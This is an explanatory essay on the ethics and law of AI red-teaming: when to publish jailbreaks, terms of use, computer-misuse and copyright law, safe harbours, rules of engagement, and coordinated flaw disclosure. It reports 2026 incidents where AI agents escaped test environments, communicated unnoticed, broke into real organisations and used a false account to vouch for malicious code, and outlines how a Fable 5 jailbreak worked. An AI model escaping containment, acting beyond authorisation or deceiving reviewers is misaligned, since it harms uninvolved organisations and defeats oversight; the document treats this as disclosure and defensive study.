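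Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, compiled data on 129 open-source offensive tools and searched malware samples and published reports for signs of them, according to Information Security Buzz (2020). He found that more and more attackers were relying on open-source tools. The groups he looked at ranged from small malware gangs to elite financial criminals and state-sponsored hackers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists groups that have used such tools, including Cobalt Group, which has used the password-stealing program Mimikatz, and CopyKittens, which has used Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits.

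Litvak's map is good evidence that criminals use published tools, but it doesn't measure how many attacks would have failed, or never happened, without them. A state agency could probably have written its own software, while a small gang might have given up. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, publication is likely to have made the most difference to the gangs.

Published tools also make some attackers easier to catch. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* describes Litvak's method of recognising malware by the open-source code inside it. Intezer searched for programs that used one such library and found many samples of tools from the hacking group Lazarus that had gone almost undetected. A developer could likewise train a filter to recognise a published jailbreak, but the benefit may not last as long because rewording a prompt is easier than rewriting a program.

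### The case from biosecurity for withholding

Biologists who study dangerous organisms have often been more cautious. *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) applies their reasoning to AI red-teaming. Lee draws on Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab, who describes the unrestricted sharing of hazardous information as a tragedy of the commons, where people acting in their own interest damage something they all depend on. A scientist who publishes a dangerous result gets all the credit but bears only a tiny part of the risk. Lee argues that a detailed account of a jailbreak could be hazardous in the same way.

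The argument is strongest where no good defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so warning the world about them may not lead to protection, and no one can withdraw the information later. Biologists still disagree about particular papers. Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and charities, recalls that in 2012 the journal *Nature* considered cutting parts of a paper on how bird flu could spread between mammals. In 2018 another journal published an account of how scientists made horsepox, despite warnings that it could help someone bring back smallpox.

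Partnership on AI expects that in most cases researchers should publish as openly as possible, because openness lets others correct mistakes and work on countermeasures. It also notes that an organisation that withholds part of its work may misjudge which parts are safe to release, and a student may then reconstruct the rest. A company may claim to be acting responsibly when it really wants to protect its trade secrets. Researchers who see a risk can choose a middle option, such as sharing the details only with trusted experts.

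How well the argument from biology applies to a jailbreak depends on what the model will reveal. If an attacker uses a jailbreak to get help with a biological weapon, the developer can fix the model the next day, but the attacker keeps the information. A jailbreak that makes a model swear does no comparable damage. The case for withholding a working prompt is therefore much stronger when the prompt elicits help with biological or chemical weapons than when it causes embarrassment.

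### How AI flaws shift the balance

When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can fix a flaw for every user at once. Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks of the Amazon report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Publishing that technique now would help attackers little. But when anyone can download a model, the developer can release a safer version but can't make people delete the old one.

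Blocking one jailbreak leaves undiscovered ones open, and the fix can have side effects. Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, though developers can still make attacks require more resources. If a published method helps attackers find similar jailbreaks, they can keep using it after the developer blocks the original prompt.

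Jailbreaks take little skill to copy. Shevlane and Dafoe note that ready-made exploit code lets beginners use attacks they couldn't have developed themselves, and a prompt that works when pasted into a chatbot does the same. A beginner may still not understand the chatbot's answer, which is why Anthropic scores hacking knowledge and prompting skill separately.

Some attacks also work on models from several companies. A researcher who tells only one company, waits for its fix and then publishes leaves the others exposed. The problem is worse when no one is clearly responsible for fixing a weakness. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits human eyesight, so there is no company to notify.

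The chance that attackers would find a flaw anyway depends on the model. In FAR.AI's ranking, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A published jailbreak for either of the first two probably gives a determined attacker little that they couldn't find for a few hundred dollars. A universal jailbreak for one of the stronger models could save an attacker a great deal of money and effort. This is awkward for job-seekers, because they have most reason to withhold the working details of the attack that would best demonstrate their skill.

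## Permission to test and the duty to contain the test

Withholding a dangerous finding doesn't make the test that produced it permissible. Four sets of rules can apply to a single test, even if the tester means well: the developer's terms of use, computer-misuse law, the part of copyright law that protects digital locks, and laws against producing certain material. A developer can waive its own terms, but it can't authorise an attack on another company's server or the production of child sexual abuse images.

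### The developer's terms

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company agrees to its terms of use, which usually forbid much of what red-teamers do. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared seven developers' policies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others prohibited jailbreaking. The terms let a company sue researchers, or close their accounts without giving a reason.

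The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended users during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Suspended users got no refund and could soon lose hundreds of dollars. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. This evidence comes partly from informal discussions among people who do such research, so it leaves out anyone the terms deterred from doing it at all.

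Researchers seem to worry more about contracts than hacking law. Those who discussed their legal risks in a Lawfare article named contract law by far the most often, ahead of the American and British computer-crime statutes. One pointed out that terms of service don't stop real adversaries.

In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that researchers without connections at the leading companies fear losing their accounts, and perhaps their chance of a job there, if they test the companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that some choose milder attacks or show their results only to close contacts. Either choice weakens a job-seeker's portfolio. Job-seekers can more safely attack a downloadable model on their own computer, where there is no account to lose, or enter a contest or bug bounty whose organisers have invited attacks on named targets.

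### The position in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers access to a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised. It isn't clear how this applies to someone who has a valid account and types a prompt that the developer dislikes. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI claimed in court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather its evidence.

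In May 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Act. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. A tester who is careless about containment could therefore fall outside the policy.

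The policy leaves gaps even for careful testers. It guides federal prosecutors but doesn't change the statute, and a company can still bring a civil suit. It also covers testing for security flaws, but much AI red-teaming looks for other problems. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, existing protections may not extend to tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or fake intimate images. In 2024 the Justice Department was considering protection for people who report AI flaws. The July 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, a bulletin on disclosure policy from disclose.io, still described a gap between the safe-harbour wording governments recommend to companies and protection in law.

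Copyright matters because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the Office refused one for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. According to Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, it refused because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change.

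The refusal did help red-teamers, because the Copyright Office stated that three common techniques don't, by themselves, violate Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. A researcher threatened with a Section 1201 lawsuit over one of these now has a good defense. But opening a new account after a ban may still breach the developer's terms, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that other techniques, such as breaking encryption for research that isn't about security, probably remain illegal.

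The U.S. Copyright Office began its next review in 2026, with petitions due by 24 August. Four petitioners asked it to renew the existing exemption for good-faith security research, and the Office issued a notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030, so the 2024 rules should apply until October 2027.

### The position in the United Kingdom

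The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits unauthorised access to computer material and has no specific defence for good-faith researchers. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, say that neither it nor the American CFAA distinguishes research from malicious hacking. Digital Watch's *UK Home Office’s new vulnerability reporting policy creates legal risks* describes concerns that people who report flaws in Home Office systems at the government's invitation could still face prosecution.

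Reform has moved slowly. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised a statutory defence in December 2025. In February 2026, he told Parliament that the government was still reviewing the Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The King's Speech in May announced that a National Security Bill would contain the reform. The CyberUp Campaign called this a turning point in *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, provided the defence was clear and workable.

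Later that month, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described a proposal that would disappoint the campaign. People briefed on the plans said the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a possible flaw, before confirming it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and they number about 300 in a workforce of nearly 70,000. They would have to do the testing themselves, and the plans did not address testing by AI agents.

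The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. This is some evidence against the government's concern, though a country might not notice or report the cases it lost.

In July 2026 the government had still not published the bill. It told the House of Lords that the defence belonged in that bill, not in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill then before the Lords. Peers from several parties proposed amending the second bill to require ministers to report within 12 months on whether researchers need a defence. *Policy Pulse* (September 2026) noted that the committee had not reached the amendment after two sittings. Even if the amendment passed, it would produce only a report.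 A British red-teamer in late 2026 should therefore get written permission from the system's owner rather than rely on the promised reform.

### Material that testers may not produce

Permission from the developer is not enough when the output itself is illegal. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain material can be a crime in some places, even in a red-teaming exercise. The clearest example is child sexual abuse images. A tester can't check whether an image generator will make them by asking for one, because a successful test would create one.

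Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments provide clear rules for this kind of testing and, where appropriate, legal protection. In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce such images. Such a scheme doesn't help a job-seeker working alone, who should leave these tests to authorised organisations.

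Nuclear weapons raise a similar problem. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, and the government has interpreted this to include material people work out without access to secret documents. Anyone who extracted such data from a model could not safely keep or share it. An outsider usually can't check whether the answer is right, since that requires access to the classified facts.

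An informal forum post, *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, suggests giving testers harmless substitutes. For example, a company could promise that its model will never write stories about Victorian England, and work as hard to enforce this as it does its other rules. Anyone who got the model to write one would show that the company couldn't control it, without producing anything dangerous. A commenter objected that security work should concentrate on real threats, and the post concedes that a company might cheat by putting extra effort into the substitute. These are good reasons not to treat a substitute as proof that a model is safe, but a substitute still lets people without special authorisation practise and demonstrate the method.

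### The proposal for safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from account bans or legal action. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer both protections, and about 350 researchers had signed an open letter in support by October 2024.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. It treats their work as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim against them under the DMCA for bypassing its technical protections, and waives the terms of use that would forbid the research. If someone else sues, the company says that the researcher acted in good faith. The company can't promise immunity from criminal prosecution, because the state decides whether to prosecute.

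The technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. Without it, a company could keep its promise not to sue and still end the research by suspending the account. The company therefore agrees to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, to reinstate those it suspends by mistake, and to offer a transparent appeal. It also agrees not to block research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

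In return, researchers must:

- test only the systems named in the company's policy;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if releasing them would be illegal;
- avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming other users;
- leave other people's data alone, and if a flaw exposes any, stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

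Longpre and colleagues say that protection depends on what people did, so criminals could not get it by calling themselves researchers. An investigator judges the conduct afterwards, and anyone who broke the law or the rules, such as a thief who used a jailbreak to write ransomware, gets no protection.

This reply works well for the legal safe harbour, because a court can examine the evidence before deciding whether the promise applies. It works less well for the technical one, because an account that escapes suspension may give its owner dangerous help before anyone reviews the case. Longpre and colleagues recognise that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty. One of their answers is to let universities and non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. That discourages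 careless approval, but it also favours researchers with institutional support.

### Which companies have adopted such terms

OpenAI made the clearest change. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour from ordinary security work to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope still somewhat ambiguous. In March 2024 Anthropic and Meta had narrower safe harbours, limited to traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Both companies also kept sole discretion to judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either could rule against a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. The proposal drew on an existing standard safe-harbour text from HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for other organisations.

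Progress after that was limited. In their 2025 follow-up proposal, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel were still asking developers for a legal exception for testers who follow the rules. They noted that bug bounties covering AI often accepted only security flaws. In July 2026, five government agencies from the US, the UK, the Netherlands and Japan issued non-binding advice that software makers adopt safe-harbour wording and drop confidentiality terms that permanently bar researchers from disclosing a flaw.

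Developers of the most capable models have turned to vetting users. In September 2026 OpenAI restricted the advanced hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to people accepted into the Daybreak Blue programme, and Google released a cyber model only to "trusted defenders" in its Fairwind Program. *Policy Pulse* objects that neither company had published its criteria and that private lists exclude independent researchers. The companies have a reasonable case for checking people before giving them a model that can break into computers. But vetting and safe harbours are poor substitutes for each other, because a safe harbour protects anyone who behaves well, including people a vetting programme has not admitted.

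### Written rules of engagement

Permission is most useful when it is specific. A tester told only to "feel free to try to break it" doesn't know whether that includes the customer database. Rules of engagement, set before the test begins, define what the tester may target.

Suppose the newspaper gives its crossword bot the power to email hints to subscribers, and hires a freelance tester to attack it.

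| Item | What the rules might say | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Named targets | The test copy of the bot, from 3 to 14 May; not the website, the subscriber database or the email provider | Stretching one owner's permission to cover another's system |
| Isolated systems | A separate server with no route to the internet; both sides confirm this before the first attack | A successful attack that reaches real people |
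| Invented data | Fifty made-up subscribers and three puzzles written for the test | A leak of real names or next week's answers |
| Stopping conditions | Stop after 500 attempts, or at once if real personal data appears or the bot contacts anything outside the server | Carrying on out of curiosity after something has gone wrong |
| Logging | Record every prompt, reply and action with the time; an engineer reviews the log each day | Being unable to reconstruct what happened |
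| Contact | A named engineer who can be reached throughout and can shut the server down | Losing hours looking for someone in charge |

The newspaper can't give every permission the tester needs. If its bot runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, that company's terms still apply, so the newspaper or the tester has to check them. If real personal data turns up by accident, the tester must delete it from the log as well as from the screen.

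AI agents make isolation and stopping conditions more important. A person who types prompts by hand usually notices when a test strays onto a stranger's computer, and can stop. An agent may take hundreds of actions while nobody is watching, and hundreds of agents may run at once.

### The 2026 tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test of their hacking ability and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged some 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI later found that its models had also used other publicly available services, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course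 On AI Regulation?* (2026).

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, the tester, did. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Keeping logs and having a contact to call are of little use unless someone reads the logs in time.

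METR judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to harm Hugging Face either, but Hugging Face's staff still had to deal with a real break-in to their live systems.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and on 30 July it announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the tests went back to April and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. *Policy Pulse* describes the models as escaping from their test environments. According to Mondaq's account of Anthropic's statement, however, the environments had internet access by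 mistake, because Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other. If Mondaq is right, the main failure was an ordinary misunderstanding between two organisations, and a joint check before the test could have caught it.

Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* says that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has disclosed incidents in which its models showed they could carry out attacks without human instruction. *Policy Pulse* summarises an AI Security Institute report on tests of seven leading models in late July. In those tests, agents acted against real targets on the internet without authorisation. One tried at length to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project, then used a false account to vouch for it.

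These incidents show why containment is an ethical duty. A developer can accept risks to its own systems, but Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not agreed to any. They gained no more from the tests than anyone else, and they couldn't protect themselves against a risk they didn't know about. The people running the tests could have prevented the harm by checking the isolation beforehand and watching the agents while they ran. Hacking evaluations need especially strong containment because they deliberately draw out a model's ability to break into computers, and the better evaluators are at this, the more damage a mistake can do.

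Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, along with its internal hacking tests and some of its riskier training. It added a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to leave the test environment, and arranged an independent review by METR. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now work in a hardened environment with no internet access by default. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). On 19 October, the British government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

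*Policy Pulse* points out that Anthropic narrowed outside testing in the same week that OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A long pause would leave governments and the public more dependent on what developers report about themselves. Testing without internet access may also miss behaviour that appears only on real networks. But evaluators can build imitation networks with invented companies and data, and this seems a fair compromise to avoid experimenting on strangers. Anthropic's requirement at least lets outside testing continue.

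The duty to contain a test also applies on a small scale. A candidate who builds an agent evaluation at home may give the agent a web browser, a command line and a saved password without much thought. Before the first run, the candidate should remove any real passwords, disconnect the test environment from the internet and check that it can't be used to reach an outside site.

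## How flaws are reported and when they are made public

Even an authorized, well-contained test can produce a prompt that works on a model millions of people use. The tester must then decide whom to tell and when. The standard practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the people who can fix the flaw, then tells the public at an agreed time. AI companies have adopted only parts of this practice. In August 2026, someone who had found a dangerous jailbreak often had to choose between signing a contract that forbade ever discussing it and posting it on social media.

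### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Suppose a solver finds that the newspaper's crossword bot gives away an answer when someone asks for its plural. Coordinated disclosure would go like this:

1. Report: the solver tells the newspaper, and nobody else, which wording works, when it worked and how often.
2. Acknowledgement: a member of staff replies and becomes the solver's contact.
3. Confirmation: an engineer repeats the trick and judges how serious it is.
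4. Fix: the newspaper changes the filter, and ideally asks the solver to attack it again.
5. Embargo: the solver says nothing in public until an agreed date, usually a few months after the report.
6. Publication and credit: the solver publishes an account of the flaw, and the newspaper's own notice names the solver.

The embargo begins when the flaw is reported and lasts while the newspaper confirms and fixes it. This gives the newspaper time to repair the bot before cheats hear of the trick, and the known end date gives it a reason to hurry. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI flaw reporting, cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' patches for ordinary software. Credit matters most to job-seekers, because an employer can check a notice that names them.

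The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between since 1988. It takes reports from people who find flaws, works with every affected company on a fix, and publishes an advisory once the fix is out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that no single company can therefore hide a flaw indefinitely. They describe the arrangement as a compromise between researchers and software companies, reached after a long struggle. Governments have since made parts of it compulsory. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a disclosure process.

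### Where AI flaws fit the process badly

Confirming a flaw is harder because the same prompt can fail on one run and work on the next. If the plural trick works 5% of the time and the newspaper's engineer tries it 20 times, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it will fail every time, and the engineer may close the report as mistaken. The engineer would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. To show with 95% confidence that a repair has cut the success rate below one in a thousand, the engineer would need to see the trick fail about 3,000 times in a row. The engineer is less likely to dismiss a real flaw if the finder reports the success rate and the number of attempts.

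The evidence can also disappear. Most consumer models run on the developer's computers, and users often can't see which version they are using. If the developer changes the model after a report, a finder without saved logs may be unable to show that the flaw existed.

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder has to contact each company separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same weakness. If one company fixes the flaw in a week and another takes six months, the embargo on publishing it has no obvious end date.

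The parties sometimes disagree about whether there is a flaw. Nobody disputes that a stolen database is a security failure, but a developer may call a jailbreak's output harmless. A repair may also block legitimate requests, so the developer has to decide how much usefulness to give up. The Claude Fable 5 case in June 2026 involved disputes over both questions.

### The channels on offer in August 2026

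Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, classified the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 46, about 17%, had made some effort to say how people should report AI flaws. Most commonly, vendors had a disclosure policy that didn't mention AI. Others explicitly excluded AI flaws or had no published policy.

The leading developers were not much better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described these channels on 3 August 2026:

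| Developer | Channel for jailbreaks | Who can use it | When the finder can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and other CBRN risks | Paid bug bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with Anthropic's express consent |
| Anthropic, cyber risks in Fable 5 | Unpaid disclosure programme | Anyone, without an NDA | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biological and other CBRN risks | Paid bug bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with OpenAI's express consent |
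| Google DeepMind | Excluded from its disclosure programme; feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | Any user | No agreed process |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Excluded from its bounty; an email address for model issues | Anyone | No agreed process |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | Nobody | No agreed process |

Anthropic announced the cyber programme on HackerOne on 30 June. The terms change quickly, so a finder should read the current ones before sending anything.

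The exclusions don't cover every attack by prompt. When Longpre and colleagues examined Google's form in January 2026, Google divided these attacks into four categories. It accepted three as security reports and sent the fourth, content violations, elsewhere. Content violations presumably include the jailbreaks most useful to someone who wants dangerous instructions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives. A user can mark a reply as unsafe with a thumbs-down button, or use a legal form to report that it breaks the law in their country. Neither option has a place to explain the method that produced the reply. Google doesn't acknowledge reports made with the button, and it warns on the legal form that it may take no action.

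An email address can be just as unhelpful. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and he and Gleave both have an interest in better channels because they find jailbreaks themselves. But Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for leading developers, and he also reports that these developers dispute how severe flaws are and set their own timetables for repairs. An unknown applicant is unlikely to get a better response.

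### What the confidentiality terms forbid

The two biological-risk bounties pay for findings but restrict what finders can say about them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express ...". OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA".

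Unlike an embargo, these terms have no end date, so a participant whose jailbreak Anthropic fixed a year ago still needs permission to mention it. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models can report it to one and then warn the other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these terms protect the companies' reputations more than the public.

The terms may also put people off. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, most of the comments on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, were critical. One user interested in the subject thought an NDA was a lot to ask. But a few forum comments can't show how many skilled people stayed away, and the companies haven't published how many applied.

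Anthropic's cyber programme is much closer to coordinated disclosure. People who find a jailbreak can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report it to other affected developers. Anthropic set up the programme just after the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to this outside pressure.

Another possible reason is that biological information, unlike most software flaws, stays dangerous after the fix. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret permanently, but not forbidding someone to reveal that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic took, say, four months to fix it.

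### A standard flaw report and FLARE-AI

In 2025 Longpre and Appel proposed a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI, so that finders wouldn't need to learn each company's categories. They wanted companies to accept reports of more than security holes, and defined a flaw broadly as any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. By this definition, a chatbot that discriminates against some users has a flaw even if nobody attacks it.

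The FLARE-AI project turned the idea into a working report form. It first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and several public databases of AI incidents. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had some way to share or coordinate reports. Their forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for a database run by the non-profit MITRE.

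Even the long forms could leave out details that developers need. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products, but most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, which a company needs to know when deciding what to fix first.

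FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Someone reporting a biased answer, for example, doesn't have to describe an attacker.

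The report has up to 30 fields. The six required ones cover the finder, the system, the kind of flaw, what happened, its impact, and a time. Optional fields include the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it occurs, supporting files, plans for publication, and a session identifier that helps the developer find the conversation in its logs. Most of the optional fields would also help an employer judge the finding, so a candidate who fills them in already has much of what a good write-up needs.

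The finder can download the report without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies and databases. The software suggests recipients based on the affected models and can convert the report into CERT/CC's format. If the plural trick also worked on a rival newspaper's bot, the solver could notify both papers and CERT/CC with one form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

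At its release on 1 July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its developers had consulted 49 experts, some of whom used early versions to report real flaws. The experts' feedback helped them remove confusing wording and add missing options, but it doesn't show that more people will report flaws or that companies will fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. Even when a better form gets a report to the right company, the company may still decide that the flaw doesn't matter.

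### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and that none found a universal jailbreak.

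Soon after the release, the jailbreaker known as Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives, along with what he said were the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also said that he had only persuaded the model not to refuse, and had not disabled the separate classifiers. The screenshots couldn't settle the dispute because readers couldn't check which model had produced the text.

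That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a different way past the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. This version comes from people familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials to share its findings, and that at least five other companies also called.

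It isn't clear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ too. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, with no details of the threat. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

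The next day, David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's side. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reports. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated. Anthropic did consider it minor, so the two sides disagreed more about its seriousness than about what had happened.

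Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, and she has given the best outside description of it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work. According to Willison (2026), she told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic wasn't paying her. But Anthropic did choose her, and few other outsiders could check her account.

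Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and these models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

This shows what the Amazon researchers obtained, but the government seems to have been more worried about what someone else might obtain. Officials told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. On that view, any way around Mythos's safeguards is alarming, even if the first person to find it obtains nothing valuable. To settle the matter, an independent tester would have to try the technique on tasks that only Mythos can do and publish the result. Anthropic says that CAISI, the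 US government's testing centre, examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's summary.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because of who had access to Mythos. Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Their evidence is unknown, and Anthropic says officials never raised the suspicion with the company. Senator Mark Warner asked whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had played a part, according to CyberScoop.

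The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. The model did become worse for defenders, but by Anthropic's count the classifier blocks the technique almost every time, so a fix was possible.

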